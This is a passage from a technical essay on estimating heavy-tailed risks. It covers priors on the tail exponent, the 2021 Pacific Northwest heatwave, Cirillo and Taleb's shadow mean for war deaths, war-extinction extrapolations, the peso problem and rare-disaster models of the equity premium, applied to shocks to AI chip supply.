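Pooling can be partial. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (Rawat, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses one ξ for the whole record but lets the location and scale change over time, because ξ is the hardest parameter to estimate and a separate ξ for each year would depend almost entirely on the prior. A forecaster could similarly give every industry the same ξ but its own σ and rate. The model also keeps ξ below 1 so that the mean is finite. This limit is reasonable for the English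 and Welsh rainfall studied in the paper, but it would rule out the tails that other researchers have fitted to wars and epidemics.

Older records add events from the same place instead of from similar places. They help only if the process has not changed and the records are reasonably complete. Chroniclers were more likely to record a plague that killed a million people than one that killed two thousand, so old records tend to miss smaller events, which makes the tail look too heavy. Raising the threshold for the older part of the record reduces this problem. Older records are harder to use for AI because the most advanced chip plants are new. A shock to the chip industry in 1985 hit plants that were spread over more countries, so its severity is a poor guide to what the same shock would do now.

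### Expert judgement as a prior

Bayesian statistics combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution for the forecaster's earlier beliefs about ξ. The resulting posterior distribution is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the data. If the prior and the likelihood are both roughly normal in ξ, the posterior mean is approximately an average of the prior mean and the estimate from the data, each weighted by one over its variance.

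Suppose experts put ξ at 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 20 shocks give an estimate of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.56. Weighting each value by its inverse variance (11.1 and 3.2) gives a posterior mean of 0.88. With σ at 15 hours, the 100-year return level falls from 890 hours using the data estimate alone to about 230 using the posterior mean. If 331 shocks gave the same estimate of 1.5, the posterior mean would be 1.36, much closer to the data. In a short record, the experts' prior largely determines the result, so a forecaster should show how the result changes under a different prior.

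Several studies from 2026 use priors to stabilize estimates from small samples. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) compared a prior on ξ with maximum likelihood in 1,000 simulations for each setting. The prior pulled the estimates slightly toward its mean, most noticeably in samples of 15 years, and the authors found that it improved on the standard methods. Such a prior suits snow because decades of measurements from many places show which values of ξ are realistic, but no comparable evidence exists for interruptions of the chip supply.

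Janotti, Pedroso de Lima and Henriques-Rodrigues (2026) take a more cautious approach in *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data*. They study survival times, many of which are censored because the patient was still alive when the study ended, just as the severity of a war is censored while it is still being fought. Their method lets ξ be negative, zero or positive. Restricting ξ to one of these cases would simplify the computation, but it would mean assuming in advance whether the tail has a limit.

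Experts seldom think in terms of ξ, so the forecaster has to translate their views into a distribution. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, asks an expert for example values of a quantity and a rough likelihood for each, then finds the distribution that comes closest to those likelihoods. An engineer might name stoppages of two weeks, three months and two years and judge how plausible each one is. The likelihoods improve the estimate only if the expert's judgements are not too noisy. Pitcan derives a limit on the noise and compares it with eleven data sets of human frequency judgements. The experts may also have formed their views from the same few events that are in the data, in which case the forecaster counts those events twice.

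#### Correcting for an uncertain exponent

Bayesian methods can help even without expert opinion. Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*, shows that future events exceed maximum-likelihood return levels too often when the sample is small. If a forecaster uses maximum likelihood with 50 observations to estimate the level that one in 100 future observations should exceed, an average of 1.22 in 100 will exceed it. With 100 observations, the average is 1.11.

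The errors do not cancel, because exceedances become much more frequent when the estimated level is too low but only a little rarer when it is too high. Johnston corrects for this by averaging the predictions over all plausible exponents, using a standard prior that adds very little information. For a power law with a known threshold, this makes the average frequency of exceedances exactly right. For the twelve shocks, it raises the 100-year level from about 320 hours to 515.

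### Averaging over thresholds and curves

A forecaster can fit the tail above several thresholds instead of picking one, and weight the results by how well each fit predicts the largest observations. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, a Bayesian method of this kind performed reasonably well. For Padua, it estimated the 100-year rainfall at 119 millimetres.

Averaging over different curves is riskier because it assumes that at least one of them is nearly right beyond the range of the data, where there are no observations to check it against. The equally weighted average of Clauset and Woodard's three fixed-threshold estimates is 20%. Someone who needs a single number can use it, but should report it with the lowest and highest estimates, 11% and 30%.

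### The 2021 heatwave that was above the limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and western Canada broke many temperature records by several degrees and killed hundreds of people. Philip and Kew (2021) led a study of climate change's role. When the team fitted an extreme value distribution to earlier years, ξ was negative, which implied an upper limit, and that limit was below the temperatures that had just occurred. "Our standard methods of evaluation didn't work," team member Geert Jan van Oldenborgh said, according to E&E News' *Heat wave 'virtually impossible' without climate change*.

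Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, used summer maximum temperatures from 438 weather stations between 1950 and 2020. When they fitted each station separately and allowed for greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperature was above the estimated upper limit at 38% of stations, which made it impossible according to those fits.

#### Why the fits failed

For yearly maxima, the upper limit is μ − σ/ξ, where μ is the location of the distribution, close to a typical yearly maximum. When ξ is close to zero, a small error in it changes the limit a lot. At a station with a μ of 36°C and a σ of 2°C, the limit is 42.7°C if ξ is −0.3, 46°C if ξ is −0.2 and 56°C if ξ is −0.1. With about 70 yearly maxima, an error of 0.1 in ξ is common, so a single estimate of the limit is unreliable.

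The heatwave also arose from a combination of conditions that few earlier heatwaves in the record are likely to have shared. High pressure trapped hot air over the region, as in many heatwaves, but a plume of moist air over the Pacific had already warmed that air several days earlier. Much of Washington and Oregon was in severe drought, and dry soil cools the air less. A longer record might not have helped, since tree rings suggest that the region had not had such a hot summer for at least a thousand years.

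#### The proposed repairs

Philip and Kew's team added the 2021 temperatures to the data and fitted the curve again, which raised the limit and made the heatwave roughly a 1-in-1,000-year event. But they could do this only after the heatwave, and the new curve may not describe the data well. Another group found that adding 2021 made the fit fail a standard test at many stations where it had passed before.

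Zhang and colleagues kept 2021 out of the fit and added other information instead:

| Model | Stations where 2021 was above the estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, greenhouse gases only | 38% |
| Plus drought, El Niño and urban growth | 28% |
| Plus sharing of information between nearby stations | 10.3% |
| Plus the tendency of stations to be hot at the same time | 3.4% |

Pooling nearby stations made the largest difference. In the last model, the 95% interval for the limit included the 2021 temperature at every station. This is good evidence for pooling, but the researchers already knew the 2021 temperatures when they built the model. The details of the model also mattered, since leaving out the measure of urban growth raised the final figure from 3.4% to 9.4%.

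Researchers can use climate models to study extremes that are missing from the record. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?*, found that a large set of simulations could produce similarly extreme temperatures, but only about once in 100,000 years. By contrast, *Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully*, an article from the US government's climate.gov, raises the possibility that warming has already made such a heatwave a 1-in-50-year event without anyone knowing. Weather forecasters using physical models and current observations had predicted the temperatures well several days ahead.

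A prior on ξ could make this kind of failure more likely. *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) uses a prior that restricts ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of −0.3. Under this prior, the probability that temperature has an upper limit is 94% before any data are included. Most fits to temperature records give a negative ξ, but fits of this kind failed in 2021.

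A negative ξ estimated from a short record of shocks is no more reliable. A curve fitted to TSMC's past earthquake stoppages could easily imply that no stoppage can last more than a few weeks, only because none has so far. A forecaster who wants an upper limit should base it on facts such as the size of the world's chip supply or the time it takes to rebuild a plant, rather than on the fit.

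## When the fitted mean is infinite

A factual upper limit on losses is also useful when a fitted tail has an infinite mean. No war can kill more people than are alive, and no shock can remove more than the world's entire chip production, so the true average loss must be finite. The average of past losses is usually too low an estimate of it, because with such a heavy tail, much of the true average comes from shocks so rare that most records contain none.

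Cirillo and Taleb developed a correction for an infinite fitted mean, using wars as their main example. It combines the fitted tail with a known upper limit to estimate a mean, which they call the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

### Two thousand years of wars

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. The list also includes mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The mean death toll was 1.07 million, but the median was 40,000.

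They used a maximum-to-sum plot to check whether the mean is finite. It shows how much of the total comes from the largest observation as the record grows:

R = max(X₁^p, …, Xₙ^p) / (X₁^p + … + Xₙ^p).

Setting p to 1 tests whether the mean is finite, and setting it to 2 tests the variance. If the mean of X^p is finite, R shrinks toward zero as n grows. If it is infinite, R keeps jumping as new record events arrive. In the twelve invented shocks, the largest makes up 62% of the total and 94% of the sum of squares, but twelve observations are too few to show a trend in R.

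The Second World War killed about 73 million people, which is 12% of the deaths in the 565 conflicts. Its squared death toll is 28% of the sum of the squared death tolls. The plots show no clear convergence for p from 2 to 4. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the mean also looks infinite, although the 12% ratio could still be falling slowly.

The fitted tail is better evidence. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths has a ξ of 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, and this estimate is about four standard errors above 1.

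### Removing the ceiling and putting it back

Extreme value theory treats a distribution with a ceiling differently from one with a power-law tail, so Cirillo and Taleb stretch the data until the ceiling disappears, fit the tail, and then reverse the stretching. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, describe the general method. For wars, it has four steps:

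1. Convert each death toll to today's population. The Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China killed about 38 million people, or 19% of the world's population. The same share of 7.2 billion people, the population in 2015, is 1.35 billion.
2. Replace each converted death toll Y with Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)), where L is the threshold of 145,000 deaths and H is the ceiling of 7.2 billion. The Three Kingdoms wars move from 1.35 to 1.50 billion. A war that killed 90% of humanity would move to 16.6 billion, and one that killed everyone would move to infinity.
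3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to Z. This gives a ξ of 1.59 and a σ of about 497,000. Without the stretching, ξ is also 1.59, because no conflict in the data comes near the ceiling.
4. Convert the fitted curve back to deaths and calculate its mean.

With a = 1/ξ and c = σ/(ξH), the shadow mean of conflicts above the threshold is

L + (H − L) · e^c · c^a · Γ(1 − a, c),

where Γ(s, c) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s−1) · e^(−t) from c to infinity.

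Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. But putting their published ξ and σ into the formula gives 30.5 million.

The shadow mean depends only moderately on the ceiling, H. When a is below 1, it grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−a). Raising the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the published figure by 9%, to 40.4 million.

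The threshold matters more:

| Threshold (rescaled deaths) | Shadow mean (millions) | Sample mean (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.8 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| 145,000 | 36.9 | 17.7 | 2.1 |
| 300,000 | 44.1 | 22.6 | 1.9 |
| 500,000 | 56.5 | 28.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 65.5 | 39.5 | 1.7 |

The ratio of 2.9 in the first row is probably a mistake. The unrounded shadow means in the first two rows differ by exactly 95,000, the difference between the thresholds, so the authors seem to have used the same fit for both. Correctly including the smaller conflicts in the average gives a shadow mean of about 26.5 million above 50,000 deaths, and a ratio of 2.1. The shadow mean is then about twice the sample mean at thresholds up to 500,000 deaths, and 1.7 times at 1 million.

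### Simpler ways to impose a ceiling

A forecaster can also impose a ceiling without stretching the data. A truncated power law stops at the ceiling and spreads the probability beyond it over all the smaller sizes. A tapered power law, like the one seismologists use for large earthquakes, multiplies the chance of exceeding x by a factor that decays exponentially as x grows. The forecaster can instead count every event beyond the ceiling as exactly at the ceiling.

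Suppose wars with more than 1 million deaths follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, and the ceiling is 10 billion deaths:

| Treatment | Mean (millions of deaths) |
|---|---|
| Truncated at 10 billion | 100 |
| Tapered, with the corner at 10 billion | 176 |
| Taleb and Cirillo's transformation | 176 |
| Larger events counted as 10 billion | 199 |
| Tapered, with the corner at 1 billion | 55 |

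The transformation and the taper at 10 billion give almost the same mean because both shrink the far tail by the same exponential factor. The taper is simpler, but it leaves a chance (0.4% in this example) of exceeding the ceiling. Lowering the corner to 1 billion changes the mean more than switching methods does.

Taleb and Cirillo argue that truncation creates an artificial cliff at the ceiling. Truncation gives a lower mean than their transformation, both in the example and in their own fit for wars (21.4 million against 30.5 million), although they write that it gives a higher one. Counting events above the ceiling as if they were at the ceiling does give a higher mean, 34.4 million.

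Counting a shock at the ceiling is right if it could be far stronger than is needed to destroy everything, as with an earthquake that levels every plant in a region. A taper is better if large shocks become harder to sustain as they grow.

### Objections to the shadow mean

#### Unreliable death tolls

Historians' estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. The highest figure comes from a fall in the census, which may partly reflect a shortage of officials to count people. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Cirillo and Taleb argue that such errors hardly matter. They generated 100,000 alternative histories, drawing each death toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and the tail exponent barely changed.

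The reply succeeds for the exponent, ξ. Each death toll contributes roughly its logarithm divided by the number of conflicts to ξ, so raising An Lushan's toll from 8 to 36 million adds only about 0.005. The same change raises the sample mean by about 2.5 million, or 14%. Random draws would not reveal a shared bias, such as chroniclers exaggerating large wars more than small ones. But the paper's fit to conflicts since 1500 alone still gave a ξ of 1.47.

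The shadow mean is much less stable. If σ stays the same, lowering ξ from 1.59 to 1.47 cuts the shadow mean from 30.5 million to about 22 million. Across the 95% interval for ξ, it ranges from about 15 to 55 million, which includes the sample mean of 17.7 million. The data therefore support an infinite fitted mean much better than the claim that the true mean is twice the sample mean.

Michael Spagat objected in *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017) that nobody else could check the data because the authors had refused to share them. *Statistics of War Casualties* (Mokhov, 2019), a bachelor's thesis that Cirillo supervised, offers a partial check. Mokhov collected data on wars from 768 to 2019 and estimated a ξ of 1.3 above 70,000 deaths, which still implies an infinite mean.

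#### Converting to today's population

Converting death tolls to today's population makes ancient wars look much larger. It also assumes that a war would kill the same share of a bigger population, which Clauset disputes. Cirillo and Taleb reply that the unconverted data lead to the same conclusion, with a ξ of 1.50 and a shadow mean at least 1.6 times the sample mean.

That settles whether the tail is heavy, but not how large the average war is. For unconverted deaths, the formula gives a shadow mean of about 7.7 million for wars above 25,000 deaths, a quarter of the converted figure. Conversion has the advantage of giving ancient and modern wars the same ceiling, because it measures their sizes as shares of the population. Without it, the ceiling for a third-century war would be only about 200 million people.

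The largest converted conflict is also open to question. Historians often group separate wars under one name, so the authors wanted to split long conflicts into periods of at most 25 years. But their published excerpt lists the Three Kingdoms wars as a single 60-year event.

#### A ceiling no war has approached

No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of humanity, so the data cannot show how the tail behaves between 19% and 100%. Under the published fit, about 63% of the shadow mean comes from conflicts deadlier than any in the data. A record of this length would contain 1.6 such conflicts on average and would have a 20% chance of containing none, so their absence is consistent with the fit but does not confirm it.

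The authors reply that their conclusions hold for any ceiling between 6 and 9 billion. That range covers uncertainty about population size, but the real ceiling could be far lower if governments collapse or armies run out of supplies long before everyone is dead. With a ceiling of 20% of the population and the same ξ and σ, the shadow mean is 16.5 million, slightly below the sample mean, so the correction no longer raises the estimate.

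The authors also point out that a Roman war could not have reached Australia, whereas a modern war could spread across the world. This is a good reason to use a high ceiling today, but it also contradicts the fit's assumption that ancient and modern wars come from one unchanging distribution. Spagat likewise criticized treating two thousand years of war as a single process.

### How far a fitted tail can be carried

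The dispute is sharper when a forecaster estimates the chance of reaching the ceiling itself. The researcher Stephen Clare extended a power law for battle deaths and estimated about a 1% chance this century of a war that kills everyone, or 0.0124% a year.

Vasco Grilo answered him in a forum post, *Can a war cause human extinction?*. He used yearly combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst 10% of years, and extended them to 100%:

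| Curve or average | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0122% |
| Generalized Pareto distribution | 0 |
| Median of the 100 best fits | 0.000000000006% |
| Mean of the 100 best fits | 0.132% |

The median and the mean come from the same fits to the same data but differ by a factor of about 20 billion. Grilo preferred the median.

Clauset objected that chance affects the largest events most, so their apparent shape is a poor guide to the true tail. He also rejected r² as a test of heavy-tailed fits and concluded that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". The data are also thin, since the worst 10% of years is only about 20 years, 12 of which were during the two world wars.

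#### Mean or median

In the comments on the post, Ryan Greenblatt argued for combining the curves using something close to their mean. If ten curves are equally plausible, he reasoned, each has a 10% chance of being right, so the chance of a very rare event depends almost entirely on the curves that make it likely. Grilo replied that a few extreme models would then outweigh all the others. He calculated that for the power law's estimate to be right, a war that killed 10% of humanity in a year would need at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. Clare found that framing compelling and suggested that his own estimate might be ten times too high.

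Greenblatt is right about the arithmetic, but nobody believes that every curve in a software library is equally likely to be right. The median has a worse problem, because a curve that a forecaster considers quite plausible can have no effect on it. If a forecaster gives the power law a 1% chance of being right and assumes zero risk under all the other curves, the estimated risk is about 1 in 800,000 a year. That is a hundredth of the power law's estimate, but about 20 million times Grilo's median.

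#### Fitting further out in the tail

Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, instead fitted power laws to yearly deaths from 1400 to 2000, using smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. With nearly half of the years, the estimated chance of extinction was about 0.012% a year, close to Clare's figure. With only the worst 32 years, it fell to about 1 in 100 billion. Grilo considered 32 years a sufficient sample and gave this result more weight because it uses the most extreme data.

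That result has three problems. First, conflicts killed between about 0.6% and 1% of humanity in each of the worst 32 years, so the fit uses data that vary by less than a factor of two to predict an event 100 times larger. Second, the very worst years all come from the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, so the observations are far from independent. Third, that war tops the list only because Grilo multiplied early death tolls to allow for missing records. Without this adjustment, the worst years are those of the world wars. The adjustment, a factor of 25 in 1400, came from the database's compiler, who called his figures little better than a wild guess.

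Grilo attributes the steeper tail above 0.1% to the limit on how many people can die. But a ceiling at 100% of the population should have almost no effect on losses so far below it. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, for example, changes a loss of 1% by only about 0.5% of its value.

A commenter on the earlier post suggested testing the method on asteroids. Applied to two centuries of asteroid deaths, it would make an impact that killed a billion people look practically impossible, even though other evidence shows that very large impacts happen. Grilo replied that the worst war years came much closer to extinction than any asteroid deaths in that period. This difference makes the war estimate less bad, but it does not justify a figure like 1 in 16 trillion. Grilo accepts that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

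#### A practical limit

If the curve is right, extrapolation adds error fairly slowly. For an event m times as large as the largest observed, an error of s in the tail exponent changes the estimated chance by a factor of about m^s. In Cirillo and Taleb's war data, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.05, and total extinction would be about five times the size of the largest conflict. An error of two standard errors then changes the chance by less than 20%. For the twelve invented shocks, the standard error is 0.25 and a year's lost output is about 15 times the largest shock, so an error of two standard errors changes the chance by a factor of about four.

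The choice of curve usually matters more. A reasonable rule is to extend the tail only as far as the plausible curves produce similar enough results for the decision. Beyond that point, a forecaster needs evidence about how a larger shock could happen, such as the number of nuclear weapons or the time needed to rebuild a chip plant.

### Ceilings on the loss of AI inputs

If the size of a shock to AI is the share of supply lost, it cannot exceed 100%. Unlike with war deaths, a shock could come close to this ceiling, because a single war could stop most advanced chip production. Losses near 100% therefore matter, and methods of removing the ceiling make different assumptions about them.

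Let b be the share of the world's stock of computing power that a shock destroys. With L = 0 and H = 1, Cirillo and Taleb's transformation turns b into ln(1/(1 − b)), which is the delay multiplied by the growth rate g. If the transformed losses follow a power law, so does the delay. If Barro and Jin's 1/(1 − b) follows a power law instead, the delay has only an exponential tail. Both approaches cap the loss at 100%, but only Cirillo and Taleb's allows very long delays to be fairly common. We cannot tell which is right from data on small losses, because the two transformations are almost the same for small b, apart from a constant.

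There is no obvious limit to how long an interruption could last, or to the delay that a complete stop in chip supply would cause. In practice, other countries would limit the delay by building plants if Taiwan's stayed shut. TSMC's estimate of five to seven years for a new technology suggests how long building them might take, although companies without TSMC's engineers could need longer.

The twelve invented shocks show how much the assumed ceiling matters. Their sample mean is 80 hours of the world's chip output, and the 95% interval for the tail exponent runs from 0.45 to 1.42. Counting all larger losses at the ceiling gives these means:

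| Longest possible complete stop | a = 0.45 | a = 0.86 (best estimate) | a = 1.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 750 hours | 123 hours | 32 hours |
| 5 years | 1,820 hours | 170 hours | 33 hours |
| 20 years | 3,900 hours | 219 hours | 33 hours |

At the best estimate of the exponent, raising the ceiling from 5 to 20 years increases the mean by less than a third. With a 5-year ceiling, lowering the exponent from its best estimate to the bottom of its interval increases the mean more than tenfold. A forecaster with so few shocks should therefore worry more about the exponent than about the exact ceiling.

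Many decisions can be made without the mean. In this example, the chance that a shock removes at least three months of output is 0.95% under all three ceilings, so a company deciding how many chips to stockpile can use that figure without knowing how long the worst possible stop would last.

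## The peso problem: estimating a rate when the data contain no event

A company that stockpiles chips needs to know both how often long stoppages happen and how long they last. The estimates so far took that rate from records that contain at least a few shocks. No war has stopped Taiwan's chip plants, so the observed rate of that event is zero, and a forecaster who uses that rate assumes there is no risk. This is the peso problem, named after a currency market in which prices reflected the risk of an event years before it happened.

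### The Mexican peso

Mexico held the peso at 8 US cents from 1954 until August 1976. Even so, Mexican banks paid higher interest than American banks, and in the 1970s the forward price of the peso, which is the price agreed today for later delivery, stayed below 8 cents. An investor could borrow dollars, deposit them in Mexico and earn the difference each year at no apparent risk. Then the government let the peso float, and it soon fell to about 5 cents.

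Suppose traders had believed that the peso had a 10% chance each year of falling from 8 cents to 5, and had cared only about average returns. The one-year forward price would have been 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 cents. In every year without a devaluation, the peso would have ended 0.3 cents above that price. The chance of ten such years in a row is 35%. An economist who studied those years would find the same error in all ten, and a standard test would strongly reject the traders' forecast even though it was exactly right.

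Rogoff (1980), in *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility*, found this kind of persistent error in peso futures from the mid-1970s. He attributed it to traders expecting a devaluation that came just after his data ended.

Krasker (1980), in *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that the usual tests can fail when an unlikely event would move an exchange rate a long way, because they assume that errors average out within the sample. If the event has a 1% chance each month, 55% of five-year samples do not contain it. Krasker used data from the market between the German mark and the British pound during Germany's hyperinflation, when traders had to allow for a sudden currency reform like the one that ended the inflation in November 1923. Earlier researchers had concluded that this market was inefficient, meaning that its prices ignored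 available information. Krasker's alternative test reversed that conclusion.

Many economists credit the name "peso problem" to Milton Friedman, who commented on the Mexican market in the early 1970s, but the attribution seems to rest on word of mouth. The earliest known written analysis is an unpublished paper that Rogoff wrote at MIT in 1977. Krasker put the phrase in quotation marks in 1980, which suggests that it was already in use.

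Economists now use the term more broadly. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) applies it whenever a market looks flawed only because its prices allow for an extreme possibility. Someone who extrapolates AI progress has the same problem but no such prices, so the data contain no sign of the missing event.

### What fourteen quiet years can rule out

The current period of fast growth in AI began around 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. There has been no war over Taiwan in the fourteen years since. If the chance of a war is p each year, the chance of T quiet years is (1 − p)^T. The highest p that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

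p = 1 − 0.05^(1/T).

For 14 years, that is 19%. A quick approximation for long records is 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If the annual chance of war were 19%, a war within a decade would be 88% likely. Fourteen years without a war do not rule out that chance, or a chance of zero. Lowering the upper limit on the annual chance to 1% would take 298 years without a war.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. The last major fighting between China and Taiwan was in 1958, when China shelled the island of Kinmen. The 68 years since then without major fighting give an upper limit of 4.3% a year. But for most of that time China's navy could not have carried out an invasion, so the early years are weak evidence about the risk today.

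#### A Bayesian estimate

Bayesian statistics gives a single estimate instead of a limit, but it needs a prior for the yearly rate λ. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which works like adding m imaginary events in s imaginary years to the record. After T real years without an event, the mean rate is

m / (s + T),

and the chance of at least one event in the next H years is

1 − ((s + T)/(s + T + H))^m.

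| Prior | Mean rate before | Mean rate after 14 quiet years | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (m = 1, s = 0) | undefined | 7.1% | 42% |
| Jeffreys prior (m = ½, s = 0) | undefined | 3.6% | 24% |
| 5 events in 100 years | 5% | 4.4% | 34% |
| 1 event in 20 years | 5% | 2.9% | 23% |
| 1 event in 100 years | 1% | 0.9% | 8% |

With the same data, the ten-year chance ranges from 8% to 42% depending on the prior. Statisticians use the first two priors when they want to add as little information as possible, yet the chances they give differ by almost a factor of two. The third and fourth priors have the same mean of 5%, but the third represents a firmer belief, so the years without an event change it less.

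Fourteen years without a shock are weak evidence whichever prior a forecaster uses. They are only (0.99/0.95)^14 = 1.8 times as likely if the annual chance of a shock is 1% as if it is 5%. A forecaster who thought the two rates equally likely in 2012 should now give the 1% rate a probability of 64%.

A single event would change the estimate much more. Under the last prior in the table, a war in the fourteenth year would have doubled the estimated rate from 0.9% to 1.8%. *Learning with Rare Disasters* (Wachter and Zhu, 2024) models share prices when investors learn in this way about a disaster risk that changes over time and that they cannot observe. After a disaster, investors in the model can rationally believe for years that the risk is still high when it has already fallen.

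### How quiet years bias a growth trend

A trend fitted to quiet years shows how fast something grows when nothing goes wrong. In the model Barro and Ursua use for national economies, disasters lower the average growth rate by p·E[b], where p is the yearly chance of a collapse and E[b] is the average share of output lost. Their figures for GDP give 3.7% × 20.8%, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. The data fit this fairly well. Output and consumption per person grew by about 2% a year in the full records, which go back as far as 1870, and by 2.5–2.8% a year after the Second World War. Postwar recovery also raised growth in the later period, so the lack of disasters probably explains only part of the difference.

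Suppose a war that would delay growth in AI computing power by two years has a 2% chance of happening each year. A ten-year forecast based on the quiet trend is then too early by 10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.4 years on average. The median date does not change, because there is an 82% chance of no war in those ten years. The error is entirely in the late part of the range, where the forecast omits an 18% chance of a delay of two years or more. At 19% a year, the highest rate that the fourteen quiet years allow, the average error would be nearly four years and the median would move too.

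The fitted trend also looks more certain than it is. The regression's error estimate depends on how far the observations scatter around the line, and a war that has not happened adds no scatter. Each further quiet year therefore narrows the interval, even if the risk of war is rising.

### Rare disasters and the equity premium

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether an event missing from the data explains why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. In Barro and Ursua's international data, shares returned 8.4% a year after inflation and short-term government debt returned 1.3%. Company borrowing makes shares riskier and accounts for about two percentage points of the difference, which leaves an equity premium of around five points. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed in 1985 that a standard model fitted to American data could explain less than half a point.

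Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors feared a crash much worse than any in the American record. Mehra and Prescott replied that the idea needed historical evidence before anyone could take it seriously, and that its supporters should identify the unlikely events and measure their probability. Without such evidence, fear of something that has never happened could explain any price.

Robert Barro supplied such evidence in 2006 by looking beyond the United States. In 35 countries over the 20th century, he found collapses of 15–64% in output per person, at a rate of about 1.7% per country per year. With more data and a lower cutoff of 10%, Barro and Ursua put the rate for consumption at 3.6%. In their model the premium is

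γσ² + p · E[b · ((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of ordinary growth, and b is the share by which both consumption and the value of companies fall in a disaster. The term (1 − b)^(−γ), where γ is risk aversion, is the value of an extra dollar during the disaster compared with normal times. A person with a γ of 3.5 would refuse a coin toss that multiplied their consumption by a million if they won and cut it by a quarter if they lost. With a γ of 10, they would refuse even if losing cut it by only 8%.

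Ordinary fluctuations contribute a few tenths of a point at most. If every disaster were of average size, a fall of 21.6%, disasters would add only about one point with a γ of 3.5. Barro and Ursua get five points with the same γ because actual disasters vary in size and the largest account for most of the total. A fall of 50% contributes 22 times as much as a fall of 20%.

The economist Ian Martin has shown that small changes in the assumed disasters greatly change the predicted premium. In the formula above, increasing a disaster's size from 50% to 60% nearly triples its contribution. If disaster sizes follow a power law, the premium is finite only when γ is below the tail exponent. Barro and Jin's size distribution for consumption gives a γ of 3.0. This is below their estimated exponent of 4.16, but the exponent's 95% interval extends down to 2.66, where the model would predict an infinite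 premium.

#### The objection that recorded disasters are too small

In *Can rare events explain the equity premium puzzle?*, Julliard and Ghosh (2012) conclude that rare events probably do not explain the puzzle. They let the probabilities of good and bad years differ from their frequencies in the data, and the standard model still failed to explain the premium. Disasters of the recorded size could explain it only if they happened every 6 to 10 years, compared with once in 28 years at Barro and Ursua's rate. They also argue that if disasters were as bad as the theory requires, the puzzle would have been unlikely to arise.

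Part of the disagreement probably comes from how fast disasters happen. Barro and Ursua treat each collapse in consumption as a single jump, although the average one took 3.7 years. If a 50% fall arrives as four yearly falls of 16% and investors price each one separately, its contribution to the premium drops by about 90%. The true effect should be between these two cases, because investors can often tell in the first year of a war that worse is coming.

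Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019) point out in *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models* that the method cannot give any probability to a disaster larger than those on record, because it reweights the years in the sample. Chaudhuri, Renault and Wahlstrom (2021) prove that the method cannot recover investors' beliefs if disasters have no upper limit. Their proof removes an objection to the disaster theory but does not add evidence for it.

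### How much of a model the data can check

Chen, Dou and Kogan measure how far a model relies on numbers that nobody can check directly, which they call dark matter after the unseen matter that physicists infer from the motion of stars. They compare how precisely the frequency and size of disasters can be estimated from consumption data alone, and from the same data plus the requirement that the model produce the observed equity premium. Their measure is the variance of the first estimate divided by the variance of the second, for the combination of frequency and size that makes this ratio largest. A ratio of 1 would mean that share prices add no information.

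They calculated it for four versions of a disaster model. All four match the American equity premium of 5.09% and are only just consistent, at 95% confidence, with American consumption data from 1929 to 2011.

| Risk aversion γ | Yearly chance of a disaster | Average size | Dark matter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.81% | 7% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.96% | 29% | 74 |
| 24 | 0.07% | 11% | 560 |
| 3 | 0.31% | 38% | 17,800 |

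(Sizes are falls in the natural logarithm of consumption.)

Without share prices, a researcher using the second version would need 74 times as much consumption data, or about 6,000 years of it, to reach the same precision. The last version would require about 1.5 million years of data. In simulations, tests had little power to reject models that scored high on the measure, even when the models were wrong, and such models tended to fit past data much better than new data.

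The measure can also show which assumption causes the problem. In a model whose disaster risk changes over time, Chen and colleagues made these changes somewhat larger and made them die away faster. The measure fell from 1,490 to 81, and the model still matched the main facts about share returns reasonably well. They warn against using the measure to compare different kinds of model, because adding parameters can lower it without making a model more reliable.

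Someone who infers the chance of a war from share prices could do a similar check by working out how many years of data it would take to confirm the estimate directly. For example, about 295 years without a war would favour an annual chance of 1% over one of 2% by 20 to 1.

### The carry trade

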